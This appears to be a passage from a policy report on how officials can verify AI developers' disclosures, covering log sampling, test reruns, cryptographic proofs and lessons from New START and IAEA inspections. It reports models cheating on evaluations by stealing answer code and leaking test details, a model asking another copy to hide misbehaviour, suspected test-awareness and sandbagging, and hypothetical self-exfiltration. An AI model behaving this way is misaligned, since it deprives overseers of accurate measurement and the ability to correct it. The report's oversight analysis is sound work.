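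The November assessment went much deeper than the one before it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. But Anthropic dropped one planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. METR disclosed this, and that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. An official could protect against dropped checks by agreeing on a written list of checks at the start and recording which ones the company later refused.

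### A threshold without an agreed measure

The November reviews also show that a number makes a claim checkable only if both sides know how to calculate it. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described AI's speed-up of its research as significant but below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report's data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

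The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't simply false, but it would have left readers more confident than Anthropic was. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR judged the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

METR's estimate depended heavily on the method. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It thought AI was responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but was quite unsure of that too. A company that wanted a figure below two, or a critic who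 wanted one above it, could have found a defensible calculation.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but disagreed about the early warning threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly already crossed. If a reporting duty depends on a threshold like this, the company and the regulator could disagree in good faith about whether the duty has begun.

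An official could prevent much of this by specifying the calculation before anyone knows the result. The official could name an index, a baseline period and a method of analysis, and ask for the estimate with its uncertainty, instead of asking whether AI has doubled the pace of research. The official could ask separately how much of the change the company attributes to AI, since that takes more judgement. The company should have to report once it thinks that crossing the threshold is plausible, say at a probability of 20%, rather than when its central estimate crosses it. If such a rule had applied in August, Anthropic would probably have had to tell the regulator what it wrote only in the private version.

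## Checking that what was disclosed is true

Suppose a developer has given precise, signed answers about one of its internal models. It says that the model's agents ran 12,000 sessions in November, that the company's monitor raised 3,000 alerts and an employee read every one, and that the model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks. An official can check these statements with anything from an afternoon of arithmetic to months of new tests. The quick, inexpensive checks should come first, because they help the official decide which statements justify spending money on the longer ones.

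### Checks that need no access

The official can start by checking whether the company's figures and dates are consistent. If the company also states that two employees each spend an hour a day reading the alerts, then over 20 working days they have an average of 48 seconds per alert. The statement may still be true, but the official can ask what the company means by "read". Similarly, a model that first ran on 10 November cannot have produced training data in October. A company that lies carefully will make its figures agree, so these checks mostly catch mistakes and careless lies.

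Comparing the disclosure with the company's public documents takes a little longer. If the company has publicly reported that the same model solves 45% of the same tasks, and the confidential figure is different, it needs to explain the difference. The explanation may be innocent, such as a different set of tools. The official learns less if the two figures agree, because the same company reported both.

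Outside measurements are better evidence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a regularly updated page of results for public models, though it doesn't cover every release. Nobody publishes such results for a model that stays inside a company. The official can still compare the internal model with the public model it descends from, and ask for an explanation if the internal one scores lower.

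### Drawing a sample from the logs

The next step is to look at the records behind the figures. Nobody can read 12,000 sessions closely, but a random sample can reveal a lot. If a fraction f of the records is wrong, a record picked at random is right with probability 1 − f, and n such records are all right with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one wrong record is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

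Suppose that 2% of the company's session records are wrong. The chance that 149 random checks all miss the problem is 0.98^149, or about 5%, so the official has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong record. The necessary number of checks rises quickly as errors become rarer:

| Share of records that are wrong | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
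| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small error rates, dividing 3 by f gives nearly the same answers. The total number of records hardly matters, so 149 checks work about as well for a million sessions as for 12,000.

The log can contain errors even if a sample of 149 records is clean. If 1% of the records were wrong, the official would still see a clean sample about 22% of the time. Single events are much harder to catch. If an agent tried to copy itself out of the company's systems in one of 12,000 sessions, 149 random checks would find that session only about 1% of the time. The official should therefore read every record in the groups that matter most, such as the longest sessions and those with the most serious alerts, and sample the rest.

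The formula also assumes that the official recognises every wrong record they check. An official who spots only half of them needs 299 checks instead of the 149 in the table. Even experts with good access can struggle to interpret what they see. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic showed it in the autumn, and later redacted, had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

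The recipient must draw the sample. If the company picks the records, it can pick good ones, and the formula no longer applies. The company should first number all its records and hand over the complete list, and the recipient should then choose numbers at random. The company should have only hours to produce the chosen records, so that it has little time to rewrite them.

The formula covers only the records on the list. A session that the developer never logged, or deleted before numbering the rest, cannot be selected. A developer that left out half its sessions could therefore pass the check. To notice the gap, the official needs an independent count of sessions, such as one worked out from computing records.

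### Repeating a test

To check the claim that the model solves 30% of the hacking tasks, the official can rerun a sample of them, but chance alone will move the score. On 50 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 30% will usually score between about 17% and 43%, so a repeat score of 38% is no evidence that the company lied.

A larger sample can narrow that range, but the official may still be unable to settle the claim. METR's 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. To calculate it, METR estimates the human time for each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time.

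According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. METR detected more cheating than from any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts it as cheating when a model tries to exploit a bug in the test environment or use a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it.

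METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), but this left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

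When a model steals the answer to a task, METR can count the attempt as a failure or a success, and neither is obviously right. The model may have been unable to solve the task, or stealing may have been easier. Counting the attempt as a failure may therefore understate what the model can do, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do.

METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that it would not fully automate AI research and development. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement was reasonable, but it relied partly on the developer's own figures, which a repeated test is supposed to check. OpenAI's communications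 and legal teams also had to approve the published account. METR changed no conclusions as a result, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A company that declared 11 hours and a critic who claimed 270 could therefore both cite the same test runs. An official should ask for the transcripts as well as the score, and ask how many runs involved cheating and how the company counted them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.4. METR first got roughly 13 hours for that model, and about 6 after people reviewed the runs and removed the successes that came from cheating.

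In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that models' abilities in AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Officials who repeat a developer's old tests on a new model may find the tests too easy to give a meaningful answer.

### How the set-up changes the score

An agent's score also depends on the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in long simulated cyberattacks when the harness preserved the important information from earlier steps. A tester with a simpler harness would have underestimated the model.

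The budget can matter just as much. When UK AISI raised the limit in its simulated attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest limit. OpenAI sensibly recommends that testers describe such a score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

If the company used a weak harness or a small budget to get its 30%, repeating the test under the same conditions would only confirm a misleading number. It is better to run the sample twice, first exactly as the company did and then with the best tools and largest budget the official can arrange. If the first run gives 30% and the second 60%, the company reported its result correctly, but the result is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

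Comparing two models requires the same tasks, budget and scoring for both. OpenAI suggests using its coding agent, Codex, as a common harness because the code is open. Open code makes the comparison easy to repeat, but OpenAI's harness might suit its own models better, so an official comparing companies should try at least one other harness.

The official should also read some of the failures. Besides refusals, they may include tasks that no model could have solved, for example because a file was missing.

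### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it suspects a test, whereas bank records stay the same when an auditor reads them. If the model behaves well because it suspects a test, it may do so every time an official repeats the test, and the consistent results will look like stronger evidence than they are.

The evaluator Apollo Research looked for one version of this problem in GPT-5.5. It tested the model in situations where high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. This gave the model a motive to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to OpenAI's playbook, GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in versions without the motive.

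Those results prove that the model could answer the questions. They are weaker evidence that it would never sandbag, because it may have realized that it was being tested for sandbagging.

METR relies on the same kind of evidence. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. Such a review works only if training has put no pressure on the reasoning.

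GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found these reports somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught the incidents and shared them, and would probably catch worse behaviour too. METR would be more worried by a later model that appeared to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR thinks ordinary tests before release can't settle whether a model is doing this, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

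Taken too far, this argument would mean that no result could count in a company's favour, because bad behaviour would be reassuring and good behaviour suspicious. To check whether good test behaviour is genuine, the official can draw a random sample of the model's real sessions, which are less likely to look like tests, and count how often the model broke rules or hid mistakes. If the rate is about as low as in the tests, the good test behaviour is probably genuine. A much higher rate would suggest that the tests make the model look better behaved than it is.

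### Running tests the developer has not seen

New tests rule out the possibility that a developer trained its model on the questions, but they are the most expensive check. Someone has to invent the tasks, confirm that they are solvable and build a safe place to run them.

New tests can be hard to run, so an official who relies on them should expect some to arrive late. After the July 2026 incident with Mythos 5, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before restarting: tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. On 1 October, the institute announced that it could resume most of its evaluations.

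A new test also stops being new once the developer can read it, which is hard to prevent when the model runs on the company's computers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect developers' secrets better than evaluators', and that evaluators' results are hard to trust fully when evaluators lack privacy.

Google and several partners tried a solution in 2026 by running both the model and the test inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the test prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* gives more detail. Singapore's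 AI Safety Institute used its own unreleased prompts, and the nonprofit AVERI used prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from an earlier generation.

The pilot went well beyond a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and UK AISI tested the same idea with public data and the public model GPT-2. The pilot's main weakness is that the enclave ran on Google's cloud, so the testers had to trust security technology that came partly from the company they were testing. A government could ask for the same arrangement on another company's cloud.

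The United States has also begun work on this. CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the test stays confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The March 2026 announcement does not mention a test of a frontier model.

### Showing that the tested model is the one in use

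Even if an official tests a model perfectly in October, the company's engineers might be using a different one by December. Four techniques can help establish whether the two models are the same, but they differ greatly in what they prove and how ready they are for use.

#### Fingerprints of the weights

If the file tested in October and the one stored in December have the same hash, a cryptographic fingerprint, they are almost certainly identical. This check is reliable only if the hash function is sound and someone the official trusts computed both hashes from the real files. Hashing is decades old, and a company could start using it immediately.

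A match shows that the company still has the tested file, but not that it uses that file to answer users' questions. A mismatch can result from compression. Companies often store a model's weights with less precision before using it, which changes the fingerprint completely but may change the model's behaviour only slightly. The official then needs evidence that the compressed file was made from the tested one, and may want to repeat a few tests on the compressed file.

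#### Signed logs

A company can use mature cryptographic methods to sign each log entry and include in it the fingerprint of the previous entry. If the company regularly gives the latest fingerprint to the official, the official can detect any change to or removal of earlier entries made after the handover. This does not prove that the entries were true when the company wrote them, or that every session is in the log.

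To check whether the entries are true, the official can pick some at random and have the declared model produce the answers again. By the same sampling rule, if a different model wrote 2% of the answers, 149 reruns have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. However, the same model can give different answers to the same question, because chips may add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that the researcher Roy Rinberg presented a prototype in May that can handle these differences. The official also needs a computer that can run the model and that both sides trust, which is expensive for a frontier model.

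*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a related idea to both fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and using the model. Volunteer computing projects used to include tasks with known answers to catch careless or dishonest participants, which took little extra work. Such spot checks avoid the need to run a whole training process in secure hardware, which the paper describes as impractical for large models.

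#### Secure hardware

Some chips can sign a statement of which software they loaded, using a key that the machine's owner cannot extract. This is called remote attestation. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used it to connect a test result to a particular model. The developer sends the encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and signs a record containing the result and the fingerprints of the weights, the test code and the test data. The record goes into a public log. When someone later uses the model in another enclave, the hardware can confirm that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log.

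The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues worked, but only on a small scale. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors, about 100 times more slowly than on a graphics chip and at nearly 22 times the cost. They expect suitable graphics chips to cut the extra cost to about five times.

Attestation proves which code and weights the chip loaded if the chip is sound and its maker has protected the signing keys. FAR.AI warns that current hardware offers limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access, and the developer may own the building that houses the chips. Baker and colleagues' plan for checking compliance with rules on large-scale computing includes security features built into chips. In 2025, they also expected that determined states could get around those features until researchers had solved several hard problems.

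Companies already sell simpler versions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that publishes which versions of the model, software and instructions it has approved, for customers to check. The largest models are harder because their weights fill several terabytes of memory. FAR.AI judged in May 2026 that current systems were typically unsuitable for using them at scale. Some announcements also make the technology sound closer to practical use than it is. OPAQUE released an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware, but Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, found that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

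If the hardware problems are solved, officials could also use enclaves to examine a model more closely. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface, so far only a design, that would let testers study a model's internal activity without getting its weights. They could use it to look for suppressed abilities, for example.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, a code that ties it to those weights without disclosing them. For each answer, it can then produce a proof that the model with those weights gave that answer to that question. The official can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the chip's maker, but must still trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof.

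Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2 November 2026) introduced a system called FlashProve. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes how it proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion parameters, roughly 16 billion of them active for each token. A proof takes up about 19 megabytes and hides the weights. Producing one still takes 70 to 95 times as much work as running the model, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

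Proving every answer this way would be impractical, but proving a random sample would be feasible. A company could commit to its weights, answer normally and prove only the answers that an official picked afterwards. It would have to keep the necessary records for every answer, and it could not know in advance which answers it would have to prove.

By default, each FlashProve proof covers only a single token. The system doesn't check the random choices a model normally makes between possible next words, and an answer that has been cut short still passes. Solberg's own system, Sable, covers a whole answer, including those choices and the decision to stop. Proving a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion parameters took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6 cents. But Sable doesn't hide the weights well enough for a closed model, because an observer could work them out after about 20,000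 proofs.

Both systems also replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic is too unpredictable for the computation to be proved. In one test of Sable, the whole-number version's top choice for the next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. If a company serves the original model to its staff but proves answers from the whole-number version, the proofs are about a slightly different model from the one its staff use. The official should find out which version the testers had.

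Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, aims to remove this problem by proving answers from a commercial service as it normally runs. The main timing so far, about 450 seconds, is for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has not yet proved that this version of the system keeps everything secret. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a lighter method, which records the whole computation in a few milliseconds and lets a checker inspect parts of it, while an older system needed 388 seconds to prove an answer from a model with 7 billion parameters. The lighter method gives weaker protection against a clever cheat because it relies on an assumption about how clearly different computations differ in their internal values.

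Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports results for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Proving a 512-token test of the largest model took about 131 seconds, while a frontier training run processes trillions of tokens.

For a public model, an official could buy access under another name, ask ordinary questions and then demand proof that the tested model had answered them. For a model that only employees use, the official would have to choose sessions from the company's log, so the proof would cover only sessions the company had logged. As of early December 2026, no government has reported using zero-knowledge proofs to check a developer's declaration, so an official who needs an answer this year will have to rely on fingerprints, signed logs and repeated tests.

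## How arms inspectors test a state's declaration

Fingerprints and cryptographic proofs can help show that a company uses the model it declared, but no official has much experience with them. Arms inspectors have spent decades testing declarations by governments with strong reasons to lie. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors compared declared lists of missiles with the missiles themselves. The IAEA, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, also had to learn to look for material and plants that a state had left off its list.

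### Checking the list under New START

The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads on deployed weapons, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that since the 1980s such treaties have required the two sides to exchange data and allow inspections to confirm it.

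The *New START Treaty* specifies when a new weapon starts to count: a land-based missile once it first leaves the factory, a silo once workers have installed and closed its door, and a submarine's launchers once the submarine is in the water. California's AI law, by contrast, uses a test of "extensive" use without defining the term, so someone has to judge what qualifies.

Some of the counting rules were deliberately crude. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry many more. Both governments knew that a side could therefore truthfully declare 1,550 warheads and have more ready for use.

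Twice a year, each side declared its totals and the number of warheads on the deployed missiles at each base. In between, it notified the other of changes, such as a missile going into storage. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number, so an inspector could detect an omission by finding a number that wasn't in the database. By February 2023, the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections.

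Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two, at places such as storage sites and former bases. The previous treaty, START I, had allowed 28 short-notice inspections, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that a single Type One inspection covered what had taken two inspections under the older treaty.

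Under New START, inspectors chose a missile base and announced their choice at short notice. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the hosts declared how many warheads were on each missile deployed there, and the inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads by eye. If the hosts had declared four and the inspectors saw five, the declaration was false. The hosts had to declare a number for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would pick, so they could not give the true number for that missile alone.

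Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten random picks would have a 65% chance of including at least one of them, by the same formula used for sampling session logs. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would be about 10%. The inspections were therefore much better at catching widespread cheating than a few extra warheads. This was tolerable because so few would hardly have changed the balance between the two countries. An official who checks a developer's records should similarly decide how large an error would matter before choosing a sample size.

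The treaty also made undeclared weapons easier to notice. Each side could keep deployed land-based launchers only at declared missile bases, and had to finish moving an undeployed missile between facilities within 30 days. An inspector or satellite analyst who spotted a launcher in a forbidden place had therefore found a breach, however many launchers there were in total. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or use concealment to defeat them, although it could still cover weapons at its missile bases. A rule that AI developers may run their strongest models only in declared data centres would have a similar effect, because an employee who saw one running elsewhere could recognise a breach without knowing how many models the company had.

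Another clause would be easy to borrow. If a side realised that its own actions might look suspicious, it had to take steps to prevent a misunderstanding, such as explaining its plans in advance. A developer about to move a large amount of computing to a secret project could warn the recipient that the usage figures would jump.

### How the inspections ended

The two governments agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its sites, complaining about reciprocal access, and that November it called off a meeting of the commission that handled disputes, according to the Arms Control Association, a US nonprofit. On 28 February 2023 Russia formally suspended its participation and stopped sending data. In response, the United States withheld its own data and most notifications, and the US State Department (2023) said it would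 no longer facilitate Russian inspections on American territory.

Russia said it would still respect the limits, but the U.S. State Department could not certify in its January 2025 report that it had. The department was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale in 2024, but thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. Satellites and other national means of surveillance could not fully replace the information from inspections and data exchanges. The department acknowledged that resuming inspections would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number of warheads.

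That is a useful way to report an incomplete check because readers learn which violation the government can almost rule out, which one it cannot, and what evidence is missing. A recipient that has lost access to a developer could write a similar statement, but its confidence would fade sooner because a developer can train a new model in months, while a country needs years to build a new fleet of missiles.

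New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had never formally answered a Russian offer to keep to the limits informally for another year. On 19 November, the presidents of the United States, Russia and China agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

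### Accounting for nuclear material

Inspectors can count missiles, but they have to measure plutonium. It can be dissolved in acid, stuck in pipes or mixed with waste, and every measurement is slightly wrong. They check a plant's records with a simple balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel starts the year with 50 kg. It adds 1,000 kg and ships 980 kg, so it should have 70 kg left. Inspectors measure 62 kg, which leaves 8 kg unaccounted for.

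The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and the IAEA's figure allows for losses during manufacture. The missing 8 kg could therefore be a bomb's worth of plutonium or a measurement error.

If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 kg, or 1% of the year's production, an honest plant would show a gap of at least 8 kg about one year in five. In about half of all years it would appear to have gained plutonium. Inspectors need an alarm threshold high enough to avoid constantly accusing honest operators. If they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 16.5 kg. The chance of an alarm then depends on how much plutonium is really missing:

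| Plutonium really missing | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 kg | 5% |
| 8 kg | 20% |
| 16 kg | 48% |
| 24 kg | 78% |
| 33 kg | 95% |

An operator who diverted one bomb's worth of plutonium would have an 80% chance of escaping this check. About four bombs' worth would have to be missing for inspectors to be 95% sure of an alarm. Halving the measurement error would halve that amount, but a plant twice as large with the same percentage error would double it. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which can reveal that someone opened a container even if the weights look right.

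Another limit is that the balance covers only material entered in the books. A secret plant with its own supply of uranium would not affect any declared balance, however accurate the scales.

### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

Throughout the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found it in place. Iraq was meanwhile developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors normally went only to agreed points where there was declared material, and had no routine right to inspect those other buildings.

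After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. Foreign intelligence, including information from an Iraqi defector, helped them decide where to look. In June 1991 they tried to enter a military site near Fallujah. Soldiers kept them out and fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed trucks leaving with huge magnets used to enrich uranium. The photographs were conclusive evidence of an enrichment programme, and Iraq admitted to it in July. Documents that inspectors seized in Baghdad that September showed that Iraq had also worked on the design of a bomb.

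To get this evidence, the inspectors needed a tip from someone outside the official account and the right to follow it up at once. None of it came from checking the declared fuel more carefully. A government that can visit only the offices and servers a developer has named would face the same limit as the inspectors at Tuwaitha before the war.

Evidence from a building that North Korea had declared contradicted its account of its plutonium. In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces in its reprocessing laboratory with cloths and sent the dust for analysis. One isotope of plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so the ratio of the two shows roughly when the separation took place. The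 dust indicated several separations over about three years. The plutonium also did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same batch.

The samples proved that the declared history was false, but they could not show how much plutonium was missing, since a speck of dust looks the same whether a plant made grams or kilograms. To find out, the IAEA wanted to examine two sites it believed held waste from the undeclared work. In February 1993, the agency showed its governing board satellite images of the sites, supplied by the United States. North Korea refused access and the next month announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It suspended that decision in June but still kept inspectors out of the two sites. An official who catches a false statement should therefore expect much more resistance to the next request, for evidence of the falsehood's extent.

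South Africa was the most cooperative of the three. It joined the NPT in July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement that September. The IAEA's member states then asked the agency to verify that South Africa's list of nuclear plants and material was complete. This was difficult because the country had enriched uranium for years without full inspections, and the plant that had produced its weapons-grade uranium had already closed.

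Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, three IAEA safeguards officials, described the agency's check of South Africa's declaration in its bulletin in 1995. The inspectors measured the declared material and compared it with accounting and operating records from the time. South Africa gave them access to these records and to the closed plants, which let them calculate how much enriched uranium the enrichment plant should have produced and compare this with the declared stock. Early calculations left discrepancies, which the inspectors reduced by going through the plant's daily records.

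The operating records were the decisive evidence because workers had kept them to run a plant, not to persuade an inspector. A forger would have had to make years of entries consistent with each other and with the uranium that inspectors could still measure. An AI developer's closest equivalents are old job schedules, purchase records and engineers' messages, although software records are easier to alter.

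The IAEA's *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations* (1992) found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. Six months later, in March 1993, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had secretly built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. The inspectors had checked material from the weapons programme, but the government had not told them what it had been for. The announcement did not mean that the list of material was false, since a complete list may not show how the material was used. But the IAEA had to add weapons experts to its team and investigate whether the programme had really ended.

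### What the Additional Protocol added

These three cases led the IAEA to develop the Additional Protocol, according to *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from the US national laboratory PNNL. The agency's board approved the model text in 1997. A state that adopts the protocol has to declare not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines, its research on producing nuclear fuel, every building on its nuclear sites, and its manufacture and export of certain equipment. These activities are connected, so a state that wants to hide one has to keep its account of several others consistent. For example, a factory that makes parts for enrichment machines would raise questions in a country that had declared no enrichment.

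Inspectors also gained wider access, generally with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or sometimes less. They can take environmental samples like those that exposed North Korea, and can visit some places where the state has declared no nuclear material. The state can arrange managed access to protect its secrets.

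The protocol does not let inspectors search a whole country. They compare the state's declarations with satellite images, trade data, samples and what they see on visits, and look for contradictions. If they find none, the IAEA can conclude that the state has no undeclared material or activities. This is not proof, because a small, well-hidden workshop might have left no trace where the inspectors looked.

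The IAEA words its annual conclusions to match its access. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, gives figures that appear to be for 2021. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 72 countries. It drew this conclusion only about declared material in 60 others, where it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared, and in 45 countries that had full safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force.

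For 2024, the agency's conclusions about the five recognised nuclear-weapon states covered only material in "selected facilities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A government could likewise limit its conclusions about AI developers to what it has checked. After testing one delivered model, it would report only on that model. It would report on all of a company's models only after searching for undeclared ones, and would describe the search.

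### Where AI differs

The nuclear balance works because removing plutonium from a stock leaves less of it there. An employee can copy a model's weights without changing the original file, so officials can't track models this way. They can try something similar with computing power, which a company can't copy.

A deleted model also leaves mostly logs, backups and messages, all of which the company controls, and nothing equivalent to radioactive dust. A surviving model gives a few clues to its history. For instance, if it can discuss an event in October without looking it up, some of its training must have taken place after that event. But this would not reveal how many other models the company had trained. The company could also remove recent news from the training data, whereas North Korea could not change the rate at which plutonium decays.

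The law gives AI officials an advantage that the IAEA lacks. North Korea could shut inspectors out, and Russia could stop hosting them, without a court ordering either country to let them in. A company has to obey the law of the country where it operates. Its government can fine it, get a warrant to search its offices, protect employees who report a false declaration, and prosecute executives who knowingly sign one. These powers are most useful to the developer's home government. UK AISI can't search an office in San Francisco, and in the autumn of 2026 it depended on American consent, so its position looked more like an arms inspector's than a domestic regulator's.

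Arms inspectors have also had far longer than AI institutes to develop their methods. The IAEA dates from 1957 and began inspecting states under comprehensive agreements in the 1970s, while the first government AI institutes opened in 2023. Yet only the discoveries in Iraq showed how little the IAEA's routine work could reveal about undeclared programmes. Before it finished the Additional Protocol, the IAEA tested environmental sampling and other new methods with states that volunteered. An AI institute could run a similar trial with a willing developer, which would leave one harmless model off its declaration to test whether officials found it.

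## Accounting for computing power and undeclared models

An official looking for a model that a developer left off its list can start with the chips that would have trained it. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips for months, and each chip can do a limited number of operations (single steps of arithmetic) in a day. An official who knows how many chips the developer has can estimate how much work they could have done, which should roughly match the work the developer declares. A large shortfall in the declared work would mean that the chips stood idle, ran less efficiently than expected or did something the developer did not declare.

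Baker and colleagues chose to account for computing power in their plan for verifying international agreements because AI chips are specialised and take up a lot of space. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms can be stored in a very small space. However, like nuclear inspectors' material balance, this accounting covers only what has been recorded.

### Four things to check

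Under the plan, companies and cloud providers would declare the large clusters they own (a cluster is a group of chips under one owner's control) and what they use them for. An inspector would then check four things:

- whether the company did the computing it declared, and got the declared models and outputs from it;
- whether those models, data and code follow the rules;
- whether the declared clusters also did undeclared work;
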